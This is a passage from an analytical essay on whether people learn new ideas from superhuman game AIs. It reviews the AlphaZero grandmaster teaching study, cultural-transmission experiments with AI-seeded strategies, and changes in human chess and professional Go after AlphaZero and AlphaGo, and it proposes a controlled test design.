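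The other limit is on the work of applying the rule, which they estimate by counting the symbols a person has to keep in mind. A board takes 10 symbols, one for each square and one for the board as a whole. Working out one move takes 34, mainly because it involves the board before and after the move. An explanation can't help if applying it takes as much work as solving the problem from the basic rules of the game. Pairs make the rules easier to apply because a player can count them on the board instead of looking further ahead.

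These formulas are crude, and the first limit varies between groups of people. You can't use them to predict whether a grandmaster could absorb a rule that confuses a beginner. Still, the experiments show why a teaching study needs a self-study control. Without one, an explanation that hindered learning could look like a success, because people might still have improved a little through practice.

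The order of lessons may matter too. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) proposes that learning one idea helps with the next if it leaves the learner with fewer possibilities to search. In the example above, learning a sixth relation raises the number of one-clause rules from 500 to $4\times6^3=864$. But if the new relation shortens the target rule from two clauses to one, the learner searches 864 possibilities instead of 250,000.

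An explanation that a language model writes in ordinary sentences may still fail to teach a method. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) tested this with active learning, the strategy of choosing the most informative examples. It compared people who learned by themselves, people who read explanations generated with language models, and people who read short explanations by experts. The generated explanations weren't good enough to teach the strategy. There was also a systematic gap between the explanations' quality scores and what people learned from them, so a high score doesn't guarantee that an explanation teaches well.

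### The grandmaster study

The best-known attempt to teach people a machine's unfamiliar ideas used chess concepts from AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues worked with four grandmasters, three rated between 2700 and 2800 and one between 2600 and 2700. The Lichess post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player worked on three or four concepts, and each test had four puzzles per concept.

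The study had three phases. In Phase 1 the grandmasters chose a move in each puzzle and wrote down their thoughts. In Phase 2 they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and the main variations from its search. Nobody explained the concepts or told the players which puzzles illustrated the same concept. In Phase 3 they chose moves in new puzzles for the same concepts. A move counted as correct if it was the one AlphaZero chose.

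The 2023 preprint gives only percentages, but the journal article prints the counts:

| Grandmaster | Phase 1 | Phase 3 | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | 9 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | 22 |

The last player's results contain a small inconsistency. The preprint gives a Phase 3 score of 44%, which is 7 out of 16, and the article still reports an improvement of 6 points, which also fits 16 puzzles. This makes little difference, since the player got only one more puzzle right than before either way.

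All four players improved, but the sample is small. Treating every answer as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 40 percentage points for the overall increase. But answers from the same player aren't really independent, and treating the study as four measurements, one for each player, gives an interval of about 1 to 45 points. The result also depends heavily on Grandmaster 1, who started from zero. The other three together went from 13 of 40 to 19 of 39, an increase of 16 points with an interval from about −5 to 38.

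Schut and colleagues make their result sound more precise than it is. They report that players solved an average of 0.85 more puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. They also report that scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. An average of 0.85 means 11 more correct answers in total. The smallest spread that fits these counts is five concepts gaining two puzzles, three gaining one and two losing one. That gives a standard error of about 0.32, so the printed figure doesn't fit the counts. A 95% confidence interval would then run from about 0.15 to 1.5 more puzzles per concept, which is above zero but very wide given that each concept had only four puzzles. The researchers say that, with so few participants, the study is only a proof of concept.

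The researchers divided the puzzles between Phases 1 and 3 at random, but with only four puzzles for each concept in each phase, one set could easily have been harder by chance. The wide intervals partly reflect this.

The lack of a self-study control is a bigger problem because adding more puzzles of the same kind wouldn't solve it. By Phase 3 the grandmasters had spent a long time on a dozen or more puzzles of an unusual kind, so they might have done better on the next set without seeing AlphaZero's answers. They might also have improved after seeing its answers to unrelated puzzles, just by learning that the natural move was usually wrong.

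Schut and colleagues acknowledge this second possibility, but reply that top players routinely look for moves that aren't obvious, so a hint of this kind should affect them less than it would weaker players. That is plausible, but Grandmaster 1 matched none of AlphaZero's 12 moves in Phase 1, so a hint could still have helped that player. The researchers used random positions as a control when they taught the concepts to a weaker network, but not when they taught the grandmasters.

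### What a correct move shows

The researchers discuss one concept as a success, the one whose Phase 1 puzzles include the bishop detour and the later queen sacrifice. The grandmaster who studied it solved none of its four puzzles in Phase 1 and two in Phase 3. Both correct answers in Phase 3 were bishop moves. One pushes a black rook into passive defence before White starts to play on the other side of the board, and the other stops a pawn advance. A grandmaster could probably find either move without learning anything from the earlier puzzles, so two correct answers are weak evidence that the grandmaster learned the concept.

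A player can also find the correct move without seeing the plan behind it. In a puzzle for another concept, a grandmaster correctly pushed a pawn to g4 in Phase 1. After seeing AlphaZero's analysis, the grandmaster said they had not thought of the follow-up, in which the queen goes to g2. The move still counts as a correct answer before any teaching, although the grandmaster had found only part of the idea.

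In Phase 3, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one, which counted as wrong. Schut and colleagues call this overthinking, and suggest that the players had learned the concept but fell back on more familiar strategies. If so, the scores understate what the players learned. To check this, you would need to know how often they mentioned and rejected AlphaZero's moves in Phase 1.

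The Lichess post also questions whether the grandmasters lacked knowledge in the first place. Everyone at that level knows that provoking a pawn move in front of the enemy king can be useful, but to see that it matters in the bishop puzzle, you have to calculate a line in which the queen sacrifice works only because the pawn has moved. The post argues that strong players often know an idea and spot it, but miss a critical move in the variations. On this view, the grandmasters' low scores reflect AlphaZero's better calculation rather than a gap in their knowledge.

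This could well explain the low scores in Phase 1, but it doesn't explain why the scores rose. Grandmasters don't become much better at calculating over a few dozen puzzles. If they did better, they were probably calculating different moves, and knowing which moves to calculate is a large part of chess knowledge. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero differs from people in this way. People learn to control the centre, develop their pieces and bring the king to safety, and these rules affect which moves they take seriously. AlphaZero never learned these rules, so it considers moves that break them. A player who learns when to break them has learned something real, even if every idea in the plan is old. The study can't show whether the grandmasters learned this about particular concepts or just became more suspicious of natural moves.

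The post also says that evaluating ideas is often harder than finding them, and one of the failures in Phase 3 supports this. The grandmaster considered AlphaZero's pawn move to a4 but rejected it because Black could reply with a rook move that tries to keep an extra pawn. AlphaZero's analysis included the same reply, but it evaluated the rook as badly placed and continued pushing the pawn. The two seem to have differed in their evaluation of the resulting position, which is a matter of judgement more than calculation.

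You could test the objection by giving players the critical variations after both their move and AlphaZero's, and asking which final position they would rather play. If they choose AlphaZero's, they had the right judgement but missed something in the calculation. If they still prefer their own, their judgement of what matters differs from AlphaZero's.

### A strategy that outlasted the machines

The route-picking experiment in which players had to accept early losses has a much better control group than the grandmaster study. Its final version, *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature Communications*. Nine of the 15 populations that began with machines kept the strategy to the end, while only one of the 15 human-only populations found it.

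The strategy works because each network has 12 nodes on four levels, hidden from the players, and the links worth 400 points start only from the top level. To reach that level, a player has to take at least three links that each lose 50 points. On an ideal network, three losses and seven of the best links give $3\times(-50)+7\times400=2{,}650$ points. A player who avoids losses can take at most ten links worth 200 points each, for a total of 2,000. An average score above 2,000 therefore shows that a player used the strategy.

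Players saw only the links from the point where they stood, so they couldn't plan a route to the top. The machines, which were small neural networks, had the same limited view. They learned by trial and error on 1,000 practice networks in about five minutes, while the people in the first generation completed six in the same time.

People in later generations first solved two networks alone. They then saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from, without knowing which players were machines. On each of four networks, they watched a replay of that player's moves, repeated the moves, and then tried to solve the same network themselves. After that, they solved four new networks alone, and the next generation could watch those attempts.

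The last step rules out copying. The human-only populations help separate the effect of practice from that of learning, because their members practised and watched others just as much. In the first generation that learned from others, players in the mixed populations scored about 405 points more than players in the human-only populations. In the final generation, which could watch only people, they still scored about 229 points more, with a 95% interval from 72 to 407.

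About 87% of players chose the highest scorer they could see as their teacher, and 90% of those who could choose a machine did so. By the final generation, every player in the mixed populations had a machine somewhere in their line of teachers.

Brinkmann and colleagues classified each population by its best player in each generation, so a population could count as having kept the strategy even if most of its members didn't use it.

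The written explanations are consistent with this, since at most about half the players in any generation of the mixed populations mentioned accepting losses. Almost nobody in the human-only populations did, except in the one that discovered the strategy, where half the players mentioned it in the final generation. Players never saw each other's descriptions, so those who mentioned it were describing what they had learned by watching.

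However, someone can write "take the losses first" without knowing what the losses are for. The task didn't test whether players understood this, because the researchers had removed the roughly 9% of networks on which avoiding losses earned more than always taking them. Testing whether players also knew when to use the strategy would require networks where it fails.

The experiment also provides little evidence about how long people remember the strategy. Half the participants finished the study in under 14 minutes, and nobody came back for a later test. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *How AI can contribute to human cultural evolution* (2026), the press release for the study, announces the beginning of an "age of machine culture", which is a broad conclusion to draw from a short online game.

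### Three conditions for lasting transmission

Brinkmann and colleagues' three conditions are that a strategy is hard for people to find, learnable and visibly better. Their pilot experiments showed that it can be hard to meet all three at once. People found simple strategies without machines, but couldn't learn or pass on strategies that required a long and exact sequence of moves. The researchers adjusted the final task until it fell between these extremes, so it shows that lasting transmission is possible but not how common it is.

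They also ran a simulation to vary the conditions one at a time. Each simulated agent tries either the obvious strategy or the better one, and its chance of discovering the better one depends on how often it tries it. If each try has a 1% chance of success, an agent with the settings for people has about a 0.1% chance of a discovery, because it makes ten attempts and chooses the better strategy in only 1% of them. An agent that makes 1,000 attempts, split equally between the two strategies, has a chance of about 99%. But the better strategy dies out after the machines leave if it is hard to pass on or if agents can't tell who is doing well. The simulation shows that the argument is consistent, but it isn't further evidence about people, since the researchers chose the rules that the agents follow.

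The advantage doesn't have to be visible in a player's own results. In backgammon, the difference between the split and the slot was too small for anyone to notice at the board, but rollouts revealed it, and leading experts trusted the rollouts.

### An earlier study in which the effect faded

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers had a less encouraging result. In *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues, 2022), 177 people chose eight moves through small networks with gains and losses. Players formed chains of eight, and each player saw the previous player's route through a network before trying the same network. Each of the 800 networks had two chains, one made up entirely of people and one in which an algorithm was the second player.

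On networks where avoiding large losses is a mistake, people who came straight after the algorithm in the chain scored about 31 points more than they otherwise would have. Those who came next scored about 13 points more, a difference small enough to be due to chance. People later in the chain showed no sign of benefit.

The players didn't know whether they were watching a person or the algorithm, but they copied about 17% fewer moves from the algorithm than from a person who had done equally well. They also copied less from people whose routes included more large losses. So they were probably avoiding the large losses that the algorithm's routes depended on, rather than the algorithm itself.

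It isn't clear why the strategy lasted in 2026 and faded in 2022, because the two experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's ability | matched to people's | far better than people's |
| Whom players could learn from | the previous player only | one of five, with their scores shown |
| Demonstrations | one for each network | four from the same player |
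| What players saw of a network | all of it, for 15 seconds of play | only the links from the current point |
| What had to survive | a route through one network | a strategy for new networks |

The first two rows probably matter a lot. People in the 2022 study couldn't ignore a poor predecessor and go back to a better one, so a mistake anywhere in the chain could lose the good route permanently. *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations* suggests that this choice is important. In that study, which didn't involve machines, 3,450 people tried to sort unknown sequences of numbers and passed on their solutions over 12 generations. A few people discovered exceptionally good methods, which survived because others could choose whom to learn from.

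The last row matters for judging what people learned. In 2022, each chain passed on a solution to one network. Players could copy good moves without seeing a general rule, and the next player might then replace a move that brought a loss with one that looked better. The 2022 result is therefore good evidence that people drop moves that look bad to them, but weaker evidence that they can't learn a machine's strategy.

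### A test for copying, practice and understanding

None of these studies tests everything that matters, but researchers could combine their best features. Suppose they want to know whether chess players can learn one of AlphaZero's concepts. They could assign players at random to three groups, each of which spends the same time on the same number of puzzles:

| Group | What the players study | What it makes possible |
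|---|---|---|
| Taught | the concept's puzzles, with AlphaZero's moves and variations | – |
| Self-study | the same puzzles, with only the correct first moves | shows how much comes from practice on this material |
| Unrelated lessons | other puzzles, with AlphaZero's moves and variations | shows how much comes from expecting strange moves |

All three groups would then take the same test, without an engine. It would mix four kinds of position without labels:

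- positions from the lessons, to see what players remember;
- new positions that call for the concept, to see whether they can apply it;
- near misses, which look similar but in which the concept's move is bad;
- ordinary positions, to see whether the players have simply improved at chess.

The near misses are the most important addition. The queen sacrifice already provides a pair of positions, because White is better with Black's pawn on h6 and losing with it on h7. A player who sacrifices the queen in both positions has copied a pattern, while one who does it only when the pawn is on h6 has some idea of what makes the sacrifice work.

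The two tests may differ in difficulty, so half the players in each group could take test A before the lessons and test B afterwards, while the other half take them in the opposite order. An easier test would then raise as many "before" scores as "after" scores. A strong engine other than AlphaZero should grade each move by how much worse it is than the best move. If moves were graded by whether they match AlphaZero's, a player who found an equally good alternative would get no credit, and one who copied an AlphaZero mistake would get full marks.

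The players should take another test after a month, with new positions and no further lessons. In the first test they may still be following a hint that they will soon forget. The delay should be long enough for them to return to their usual habits, since the grandmasters' comments suggest that old habits compete with what they have just learned.

Players should also write down the idea before they learn their scores. Ai and colleagues graded such answers from 0 to 4. In the Island Game, someone who wrote only that a move makes a pair would get a 1. To get a 4, they would have to give the reason, for example that the opponent can't win at once and can block only one of two pairs. In chess there is no agreed statement of AlphaZero's concepts to grade against, but researchers could give a player's explanation to someone who has never seen the concept and test whether it helps that person more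 than self-study does. This is Michie's criterion with a person as the teacher. A poor explanation shouldn't cancel a good score, because a player may have learned the idea without being able to describe it.

The results could then be read like this:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Taught players do better only on positions from the lessons | they memorised answers |
| Taught and self-study players improve equally | practice, not the machine's variations |
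| Taught players and those with unrelated lessons improve equally | a general habit of looking for strange moves |
| Taught players do best on new positions but fail the near misses | they learned a procedure but not when it applies |
| Taught players do best on both, and still do a month later | they learned the concept |

This test needs more people than the grandmaster study had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 25% and 45% correct, you need about 85 answers in each group, and more if answers from the same player resemble each other. Strong amateurs are easier to find than world champions, but they may be the wrong people to test. If the concepts are too complicated for them, the lessons could make them play worse, as some lessons did in the Island Game.

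The same design would work outside chess. For a proof technique, the near misses would be problems that look suitable but on which the technique fails, as the chain method does on Erdős problem 143. The design is much harder to apply to professionals who have already spent years with engines, because there is no longer a comparable group who haven't used them. Researchers who study professional Go have therefore had to look for signs of memorisation in game records.

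## What changed in human chess after AlphaZero

Schut and colleagues used puzzles to test grandmasters on AlphaZero's ideas. Other professionals had been studying its games since December 2017, and if they learned anything, their own games since then should show signs of it.

### AlphaZero's playing style

That month, DeepMind published ten games from a 100-game match in which AlphaZero crushed Stockfish, then the strongest available engine. A year later it published 200 more. DeepMind (2018) claimed that AlphaZero had added novel ideas to the human ones it rediscovered. Players who studied the games kept pointing to the same three habits:

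- AlphaZero often advances a rook's pawn, one of the two pawns at the edges of the board, until it stands close to the enemy king.
- It gives up pawns and pieces for advantages that may take dozens of moves to matter.
- It takes squares away from the enemy king and other pieces until they can hardly move.

An interview in MIT Technology Review describes a game in which AlphaZero gave up four pawns in a row and offered a fifth, while Stockfish rated its own position as winning.

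*Game Changer* (Sadler and Regan, 2019), a book based on interviews with AlphaZero's developers and on many unpublished games, suggests a reason for this style. Stockfish 8 scored positions in pawns by adding up hundreds of human-defined features, and it used the score from the best line it found. AlphaZero's network instead estimated the expected score, so 0.657 meant 65.7% of the points on average. Its search averaged these estimates over the lines it examined, so a position with many promising continuations could rate highly before the search had found a win in any of them.

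The first ten games, which DeepMind chose, did a lot to create AlphaZero's reputation for aggression. Peter Heine Nielsen led the analysis team of Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion. In *When Magnus met AlphaZero* (2019), he thinks the later games support this reputation, but he also points out that AlphaZero preferred the Berlin Defence, a very solid opening, as Black.

### One sacrifice, move by move

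In one game against Stockfish, which Sadler and Regan call "Endgame class", AlphaZero plays Black. After White's 31st move, each side has two rooks, two minor pieces (bishops or knights) and six pawns. One of AlphaZero's pawns is on a3, two squares from becoming a queen. Sadler, a grandmaster, considered this pawn one of Black's strongest assets.

AlphaZero let White's knight take it. Meanwhile, it ran another pawn from g7 down to g3, which led to this position after Black's 34th move (White's pieces are the outlined ones):

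| | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | | | | ♜ | ♚ | | | |
| 7 | | | | ♝ | ♝ | | | |
| 6 | | ♟ | | | | | | |
| 5 | | | ♟ | | ♙ | ♟ | | ♜ |
| 4 | | | | | | ♙ | | ♟ |
| 3 | ♘ | | ♙ | | | | ♟ | ♙ |
| 2 | ♙ | | | ♖ | ♖ | ♗ | ♙ | |
| 1 | | | | | | | ♔ | |

White is a pawn ahead, but the white king on g1 can get out only through f1. Pawns capture diagonally, so the black pawn on g3 guards f2 and h2. It also blocks White's pawn on g2, and Black's pawn on h4 blocks the one on h3.

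AlphaZero closed that exit on move 46 by moving a bishop to c4, where it guarded the diagonal through e2 to f1. It evened the pawn count on move 50, and White resigned after move 57. Each side then had a rook, two minor pieces and four pawns, so material was equal by the usual piece values. But a black pawn was about to advance down the c-file, and White's king couldn't get out to stop it and White's knight was too far away to help.

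### How the ideas reached players

DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so at first players had only its games to study. Nielsen recalls that after the first ten games appeared, he and his colleagues kept preparing with Stockfish because they had nothing else to use.

*Game Changer* came out in January 2019, during a tournament in Wijk aan Zee, the Netherlands, where many of the world's best players were competing. It explained AlphaZero's habits in words, including a chapter on the rook's pawn, and analysed some of its opening ideas in detail. By then players could also analyse any position with Leela Chess Zero, the open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. Stockfish 12, released in September 2020, combined a neural network with Stockfish's fast conventional search and was free.

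Professionals use these engines mainly to prepare openings. They work out at home which moves to play against a particular opponent, and then memorise them. In *How the AI Revolution Impacted Chess (1/2)* (2022), the chess author Joshua Doknjas gives an example from 2019 in which older and newer engines evaluated a position differently. In one line of the Catalan opening, Black wins a pawn and White gets lasting pressure. The older engines rated Black's position as good enough, and Hikaru Nakamura had got good positions from the line in several games. Alexander Grischuk, whose view of the position matched the newer engines' evaluation, played White and won, pushing his rook's pawn to h6 to restrict Black's king. Doknjas notes that Black could still have reached a satisfactory position with a better 25th move.

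Players don't always learn from the engines they use. *AI-powered mechanisms as judges* cites a player who said that he had learned a huge amount from neural-network engines, but that some others had used them wrongly and hadn't benefited.

### Carlsen in 2019

At a tournament in Stavanger in June 2019, Carlsen told the press, "In essence I have become a very different player in terms of style". He credited AlphaZero and the grandmaster Daniil Dubov.

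His game there against Shakhriyar Mamedyarov shows what he meant. Black had castled and had a bishop on g7, just in front of the king. Carlsen let Black take a pawn on the far side of the board, then pushed his rook's pawn three times in a row, to h4, h5 and h6. The bishop retreated to the corner at h8. The white pawn on h6 now guarded g7, and Black's own pieces filled every other square around the king, so it had no legal move. Black was a pawn ahead and faced no immediate threat, but Nielsen considers Black's position strategically lost. Mamedyarov still managed to draw.

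Two months earlier, in another game between the two, Mamedyarov could have pushed his own rook's pawn to h3. He didn't, and according to Nielsen, nobody gave that position any attention in the live commentary or at the press conference. Nielsen thinks AlphaZero would probably have played the move.

Some of Carlsen's opening moves can be traced to AlphaZero more directly. In a tie-break game against Wesley So, he used a pawn sacrifice that AlphaZero had found in a training game and that *Game Changer* analyses. His win against Maxim Matlakov is more informative because Matlakov departed from the AlphaZero game that theirs had closely followed, one against Stockfish. The two games would have reached the same position if Matlakov had retreated his queen to a different square on move 13. Carlsen still followed AlphaZero's plan to stay a pawn down, allow Black an advanced pawn on c3 and build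 up pressure. Nielsen says that on move 21 Carlsen had the right plan but chose the wrong move. This looks more like learning than copying, although Carlsen's team may also have prepared for Matlakov's actual move.

Nielsen worked for Carlsen and picked these games to illustrate AlphaZero's influence, so readers can't tell from them how often Carlsen played this way or whether he had done so before.

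### A causal claim

In their 2022 paper *AlphaZero Ideas*, Julio González-Díaz and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta tried to show that AlphaZero had caused such a change. The abstract, reprinted in a Marginal Revolution blog post of the same title, describes the study as the first causal evidence that an AI system which learned without human examples can give people new ideas. The study examines how AlphaZero's introduction affected the world's leading players. It finds that "at least the player with the highest classical rating" in history, Carlsen, learned and adopted new ideas from AlphaZero. According to the post, the paper emphasises pushes of the h-pawn, the rook's pawn on the side where kings usually castle.

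The abstract calls AlphaZero's arrival an "exogenous shock", meaning that it came from outside the thing under study. That is reasonable, because DeepMind built AlphaZero for AI research and not in response to changes in how grandmasters played. But Carlsen's work with Dubov and the arrival of Leela could have changed his play at the same time, so a change can't simply be attributed to AlphaZero. Comparing him with other top players would remove influences they all shared, but it would also remove part of AlphaZero's effect, because those players could read the same games and the same book. With only one player, it is also hard to rule out a personal reason for changing style.

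*Diversifying AI* (2023), a later paper on AlphaZero, cites the study to support its claim that AlphaZero has influenced the style of professional players in general. The study's abstract supports this for only one player.

Marginal Revolution also doubts that the effect was large. It doubts that AlphaZero contributed much to Carlsen's 2019, when he didn't lose a classical game, and it describes "barely noticeable overall gains in move quality" among the top players who adopted AlphaZero's ideas. The post argues that more improvement will come from ordinary endgame study and from the internet, which helps to find good players and lets them play more.

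Counts of moves would be better evidence than either opinion. Doknjas reports that 3.h4, a push of the rook's pawn on White's third move, rose sharply in popularity against the Grünfeld Defence from 2019, but he gives no figures. A count would need to cover the years before 2017 too, because AlphaZero can't have started a trend that was already under way. On a Chess.com forum thread, *Have lines including h4 been on the rise since AlphaZero*, one poster claims that "GingerGM", the online name of the English grandmaster Simon Williams, had played 3.h4 at least ten times before 2017.

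### Draws and ratings after 2020

Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, examined whether neural-network engines affected game results, rather than moves. They compared 2.9 million classical games from before the Covid pandemic with about 800,000 played between September 2021 and November 2023. Stockfish 12 came out between the two periods. The share of draws rose from about 24% to 28%. Among games between the same two players with the same colours in both periods, the share rose from 30% to 34%, so the change isn't mainly due to different people playing.

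Stronger players draw more often, so the increase suggests that people now play better than their ratings indicate. By this measure, players rated 2000 after the pandemic resemble players rated 2144 before it. Yet the ratings themselves hardly changed, and the formula for updating them explains how that is possible:

$$R'=R+K\,(S-q),\qquad q=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R-R_{\text{opp}})/400}}$$

Here $R$ is a player's rating and $R_{\text{opp}}$ the opponent's, $S$ is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, and $K$ sets the size of the rating change. The expected score $q$ depends only on the difference between the ratings, so ratings need not change if everyone improves by the same amount. More draws need not change ratings either, if they replace wins and losses about equally. White's wins fell by 1.7 percentage points and Black's by 2.5, which adds less than half a point to White's total score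 over 100 games.

The study covers ordinary tournament players as well as the elite, and its results fit the idea that players at every level gained from better engines. But Ben-Moshe and Genesove had no data on moves, openings or engine use. During the pandemic, players also had about 18 months to practise online while tournament play shrank, which could have produced a similar gap between strength and rating. So the extra draws are at best indirect evidence that neural-network engines helped, and they don't show that anyone learned AlphaZero's particular ideas.

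### Human precedents

Sadler and Regan themselves give a strong precedent for the rook's-pawn advance. In 2007, ten years before AlphaZero's first games appeared, Carlsen beat Vasily Ivanchuk with a plan that began by pushing his rook's pawn to h4 and h5 against a Grünfeld set-up. Ivanchuk weakened his king's position to meet the threat of another push, and lost a piece a few moves later. In 2011 the grandmaster Kiril Georgiev made the same two pawn moves from the same position and got a clear advantage.

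Restricting the enemy king isn't new either. In 2000 Judit Polgar beat Laurent Fressinet by putting her queen on f6, where it tied down both his king and the rook beside it. Sadler and Regan print this game next to one in which AlphaZero's rook on f6 helps shut Stockfish's queen in a corner.

The Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen was known for advancing his rook's pawns half a century before AlphaZero. Doknjas says that the advance is "not at all new" and that the newer engines just rate it much more highly.

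The push from h5 to h6 is a better candidate for a new idea. Traditionally, players often advanced the pawn to h5 to exchange on g6 and open a path for the rook. Pushing on to h6 keeps that path closed but takes squares from the opposing king for the rest of the game. In a line that Doknjas examines, most of the older engines choose the exchange, while he considers the push the critical try for an advantage. thechesscorner64, in *How AlphaZero(AZ) and top grandmasters use the h-pawn !*, also attributes the push to h5 to Fischer and Kasparov and the push to h6 to AI. That is only a blog post, and a search of old game collections for early pushes to h6 might well prove the claim wrong.

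AlphaZero also pushed its h-pawn when an attack on the king looked unlikely. In one test game in the Grünfeld, it pushed the pawn to h6 after the players had exchanged queens, and it still cramped Black's king and won.

### When a revised estimate is new knowledge

If the rook's-pawn advance is old, AlphaZero may have contributed a better estimate of how often it works. Players have revised such estimates without machines. *How AlphaZero Learns Chess* reports that players considered the Berlin Defence somewhat passive until Vladimir Kramnik used it successfully against Garry Kasparov in their 2000 world championship match, and that people also took time to find effective ways to play it. The opening's defining moves stayed the same, but players knew more about it afterwards.

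Matthew Lai, one of AlphaZero's developers, explained to Sadler and Regan why a program might value old ideas differently. Programmers had long known about piece mobility and attacks on the king, but conventional engines applied these ideas with little regard to the position, so the ideas had to be given low weights to avoid harm in positions where they didn't apply. A neural network can give an idea a lot of weight in some positions and almost none in others.

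Knowing when to push the rook's pawn can matter even if the push gains nothing on average. Suppose the push gains 0.6 of a pawn in one position out of four and loses 0.2 in each of the other three. The average gain is $(0.6-3\times0.2)/4=0$. The best fixed bonus an engine could give the push would be zero, and a player who judged by average results would conclude that it makes no difference. But a player who can recognise the right positions gains 0.6 of a pawn with each push.

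"Push the rook's pawn more often" is therefore a poor summary of what players can learn from AlphaZero. According to Marginal Revolution, many weak players liked such moves before AlphaZero, "though perhaps not for the right reasons". A revised estimate of the push's value is new knowledge if it identifies the positions where the push works, nobody had worked that out before, and it is correct.

Some evidence suggests that players have learned when the push works, and not just the move itself. In *A model Grunfeld for White*, Sadler now calls the march of the rook's pawn a well-known theme in modern human chess, so people have also had to learn to defend against it. At the 2021 Candidates tournament, Maxime Vachier-Lagrave met 3.h4 with a new move order that delayed castling. Doknjas explains that this makes the push to h5 less dangerous, because Black can take the pawn while the king is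 still safe in the centre. An engine may have suggested the move order, but a player can understand the reason for it and use that reason in other openings.

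## What changed in professional Go after AlphaGo

Research on professional Go includes counts of moves from long before and after AlphaGo's arrival, which the chess evidence mostly lacks. The break between the two periods is also sharper than in chess, where engines had been stronger than any human for about ten years when AlphaZero appeared. No Go program had beaten a top professional in an even match before March 2016, when AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol by four games to one.

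### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19×19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Stones never move, but a connected group is removed if the opponent fills every empty point next to it. Territory is easiest to surround near the edge, while stones further in have more influence over the centre. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) quotes a proverb about this trade-off: the fourth line from the edge brings influence, the third brings territory, and the second brings only defeat.

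On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a black stone on the fifth line, diagonally next to a white stone on the fourth. Professionals usually avoided this move because White can answer by extending along the fourth line and securing a lot of territory underneath. AlphaGo accepted that in return for influence, and won the game.

DeepMind gives the move a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used. The estimate came from a network trained to predict human moves, so it measures how rarely a strong player would choose that point. According to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, the training data held around 30 million moves from 160,000 online games. AlphaGo had therefore learned what people normally do and, after further training and search, preferred something else. But people can find improbable moves too. DeepMind gives the same odds for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which helped him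 to his only win.

Move 37 also showed only what AlphaGo would play in one position. Players couldn't ask AlphaGo when else it would play on the fifth line, or why.

### A corner sequence with two exchanges left out

Later games gave professionals a procedure they could try themselves. Many games begin with a stone on the 4-4 point of a corner, four lines from both edges. The opponent can invade underneath it at the 3-3 point and take the corner, but the defender gets a wall of stones facing the centre. Professionals had thought the wall was worth far more than the corner early in the game, so they waited to invade until other stones nearby made it more attractive.

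AlphaGo invaded the corner early in the game. In the old sequence, the invader finishes with two moves that make the corner safer, but the defender's replies strengthen the wall around it. Lin (2017) describes in *A new perspective on the star point and the implications thereof* how AlphaGo left out both exchanges in online games it played under the name Master. He calls the exchanges a blind spot because everyone who had learned the sequence played them automatically. The invasion itself was old, and beginners had always tried it too early, but AlphaGo's new version works near the start of the game.

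Professionals then worked out a reason for the invasion. Li Zhe argued that it takes away the room the 4-4 stone needs to settle along the edge, so the wall can become a target instead of an asset. In April 2017 he invaded on move 7 and then played against the wall. Less than three weeks later, the world champion Ke Jie invaded on move 6. AlphaGo had shown only moves, so the explanation came from humans, as did Robertie's rule for the backgammon openings.

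In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) measured changes in corner play using the first eight moves in each corner of professional games from 2003 to 2021. They found 80,952 different patterns. The pattern that became most common after strong engines arrived had almost never appeared before, and its share soon reached 18.7%.

Variety fell at the same time. The researchers squared each pattern's share and added the results. This sum rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, which is like going from 200 equally common patterns to 20, since $n$ equally common patterns give a sum of $1/n$.

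### Scoring 5.8 million moves

New openings aren't necessarily better ones. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, tried to measure both novelty and quality. They took up to 60 moves from the start of each professional game played between 1950 and 2021, about 5.8 million moves in all. KataGo, an open-source engine, then chose its own move in every position, using 10,000 simulations for each, and estimated the chance of winning after its move and after the human one. The Decision Quality Index is

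$$\text{DQI}=100-(W_{\text{KataGo's move}}-W_{\text{human move}}),$$

where each $W$ is a win rate in per cent. If KataGo's move would win 52% of the time and the player's move 49%, the player scores 97.

The Novelty Index is 60 minus the number of the first move that makes a game's sequence different from every earlier one in the data, so calculating it doesn't require a Go engine. For example, the sequence dd, pp, dp, pd puts a stone on the 4-4 point of each corner in turn (the letters give the column and row). If earlier games open with dd, pp, dp but none continues with pd, move 4 is the novel move and the game scores 56.

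Decision quality was nearly flat from 1950 to 2016 and then rose sharply. The first ten moves may have improved slightly during the 1980s, but that improvement later disappeared. Shin and colleagues suggest that players might have found better openings and dropped them without realising their value, as backgammon players once did with the split.

Novelty also jumped after 2016, even though corner play was becoming less varied and a growing database should push the first new move later. Novelty could rise while corner play became less varied if players left the old lines early and then settled on a small number of new ones.

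### Did novel moves become better than familiar ones?

To connect the two measures, Shin and colleagues fitted this equation to all the moves:

$$\text{DQI}=\beta_1A+\beta_2N+\beta_3AN+\text{adjustments}$$

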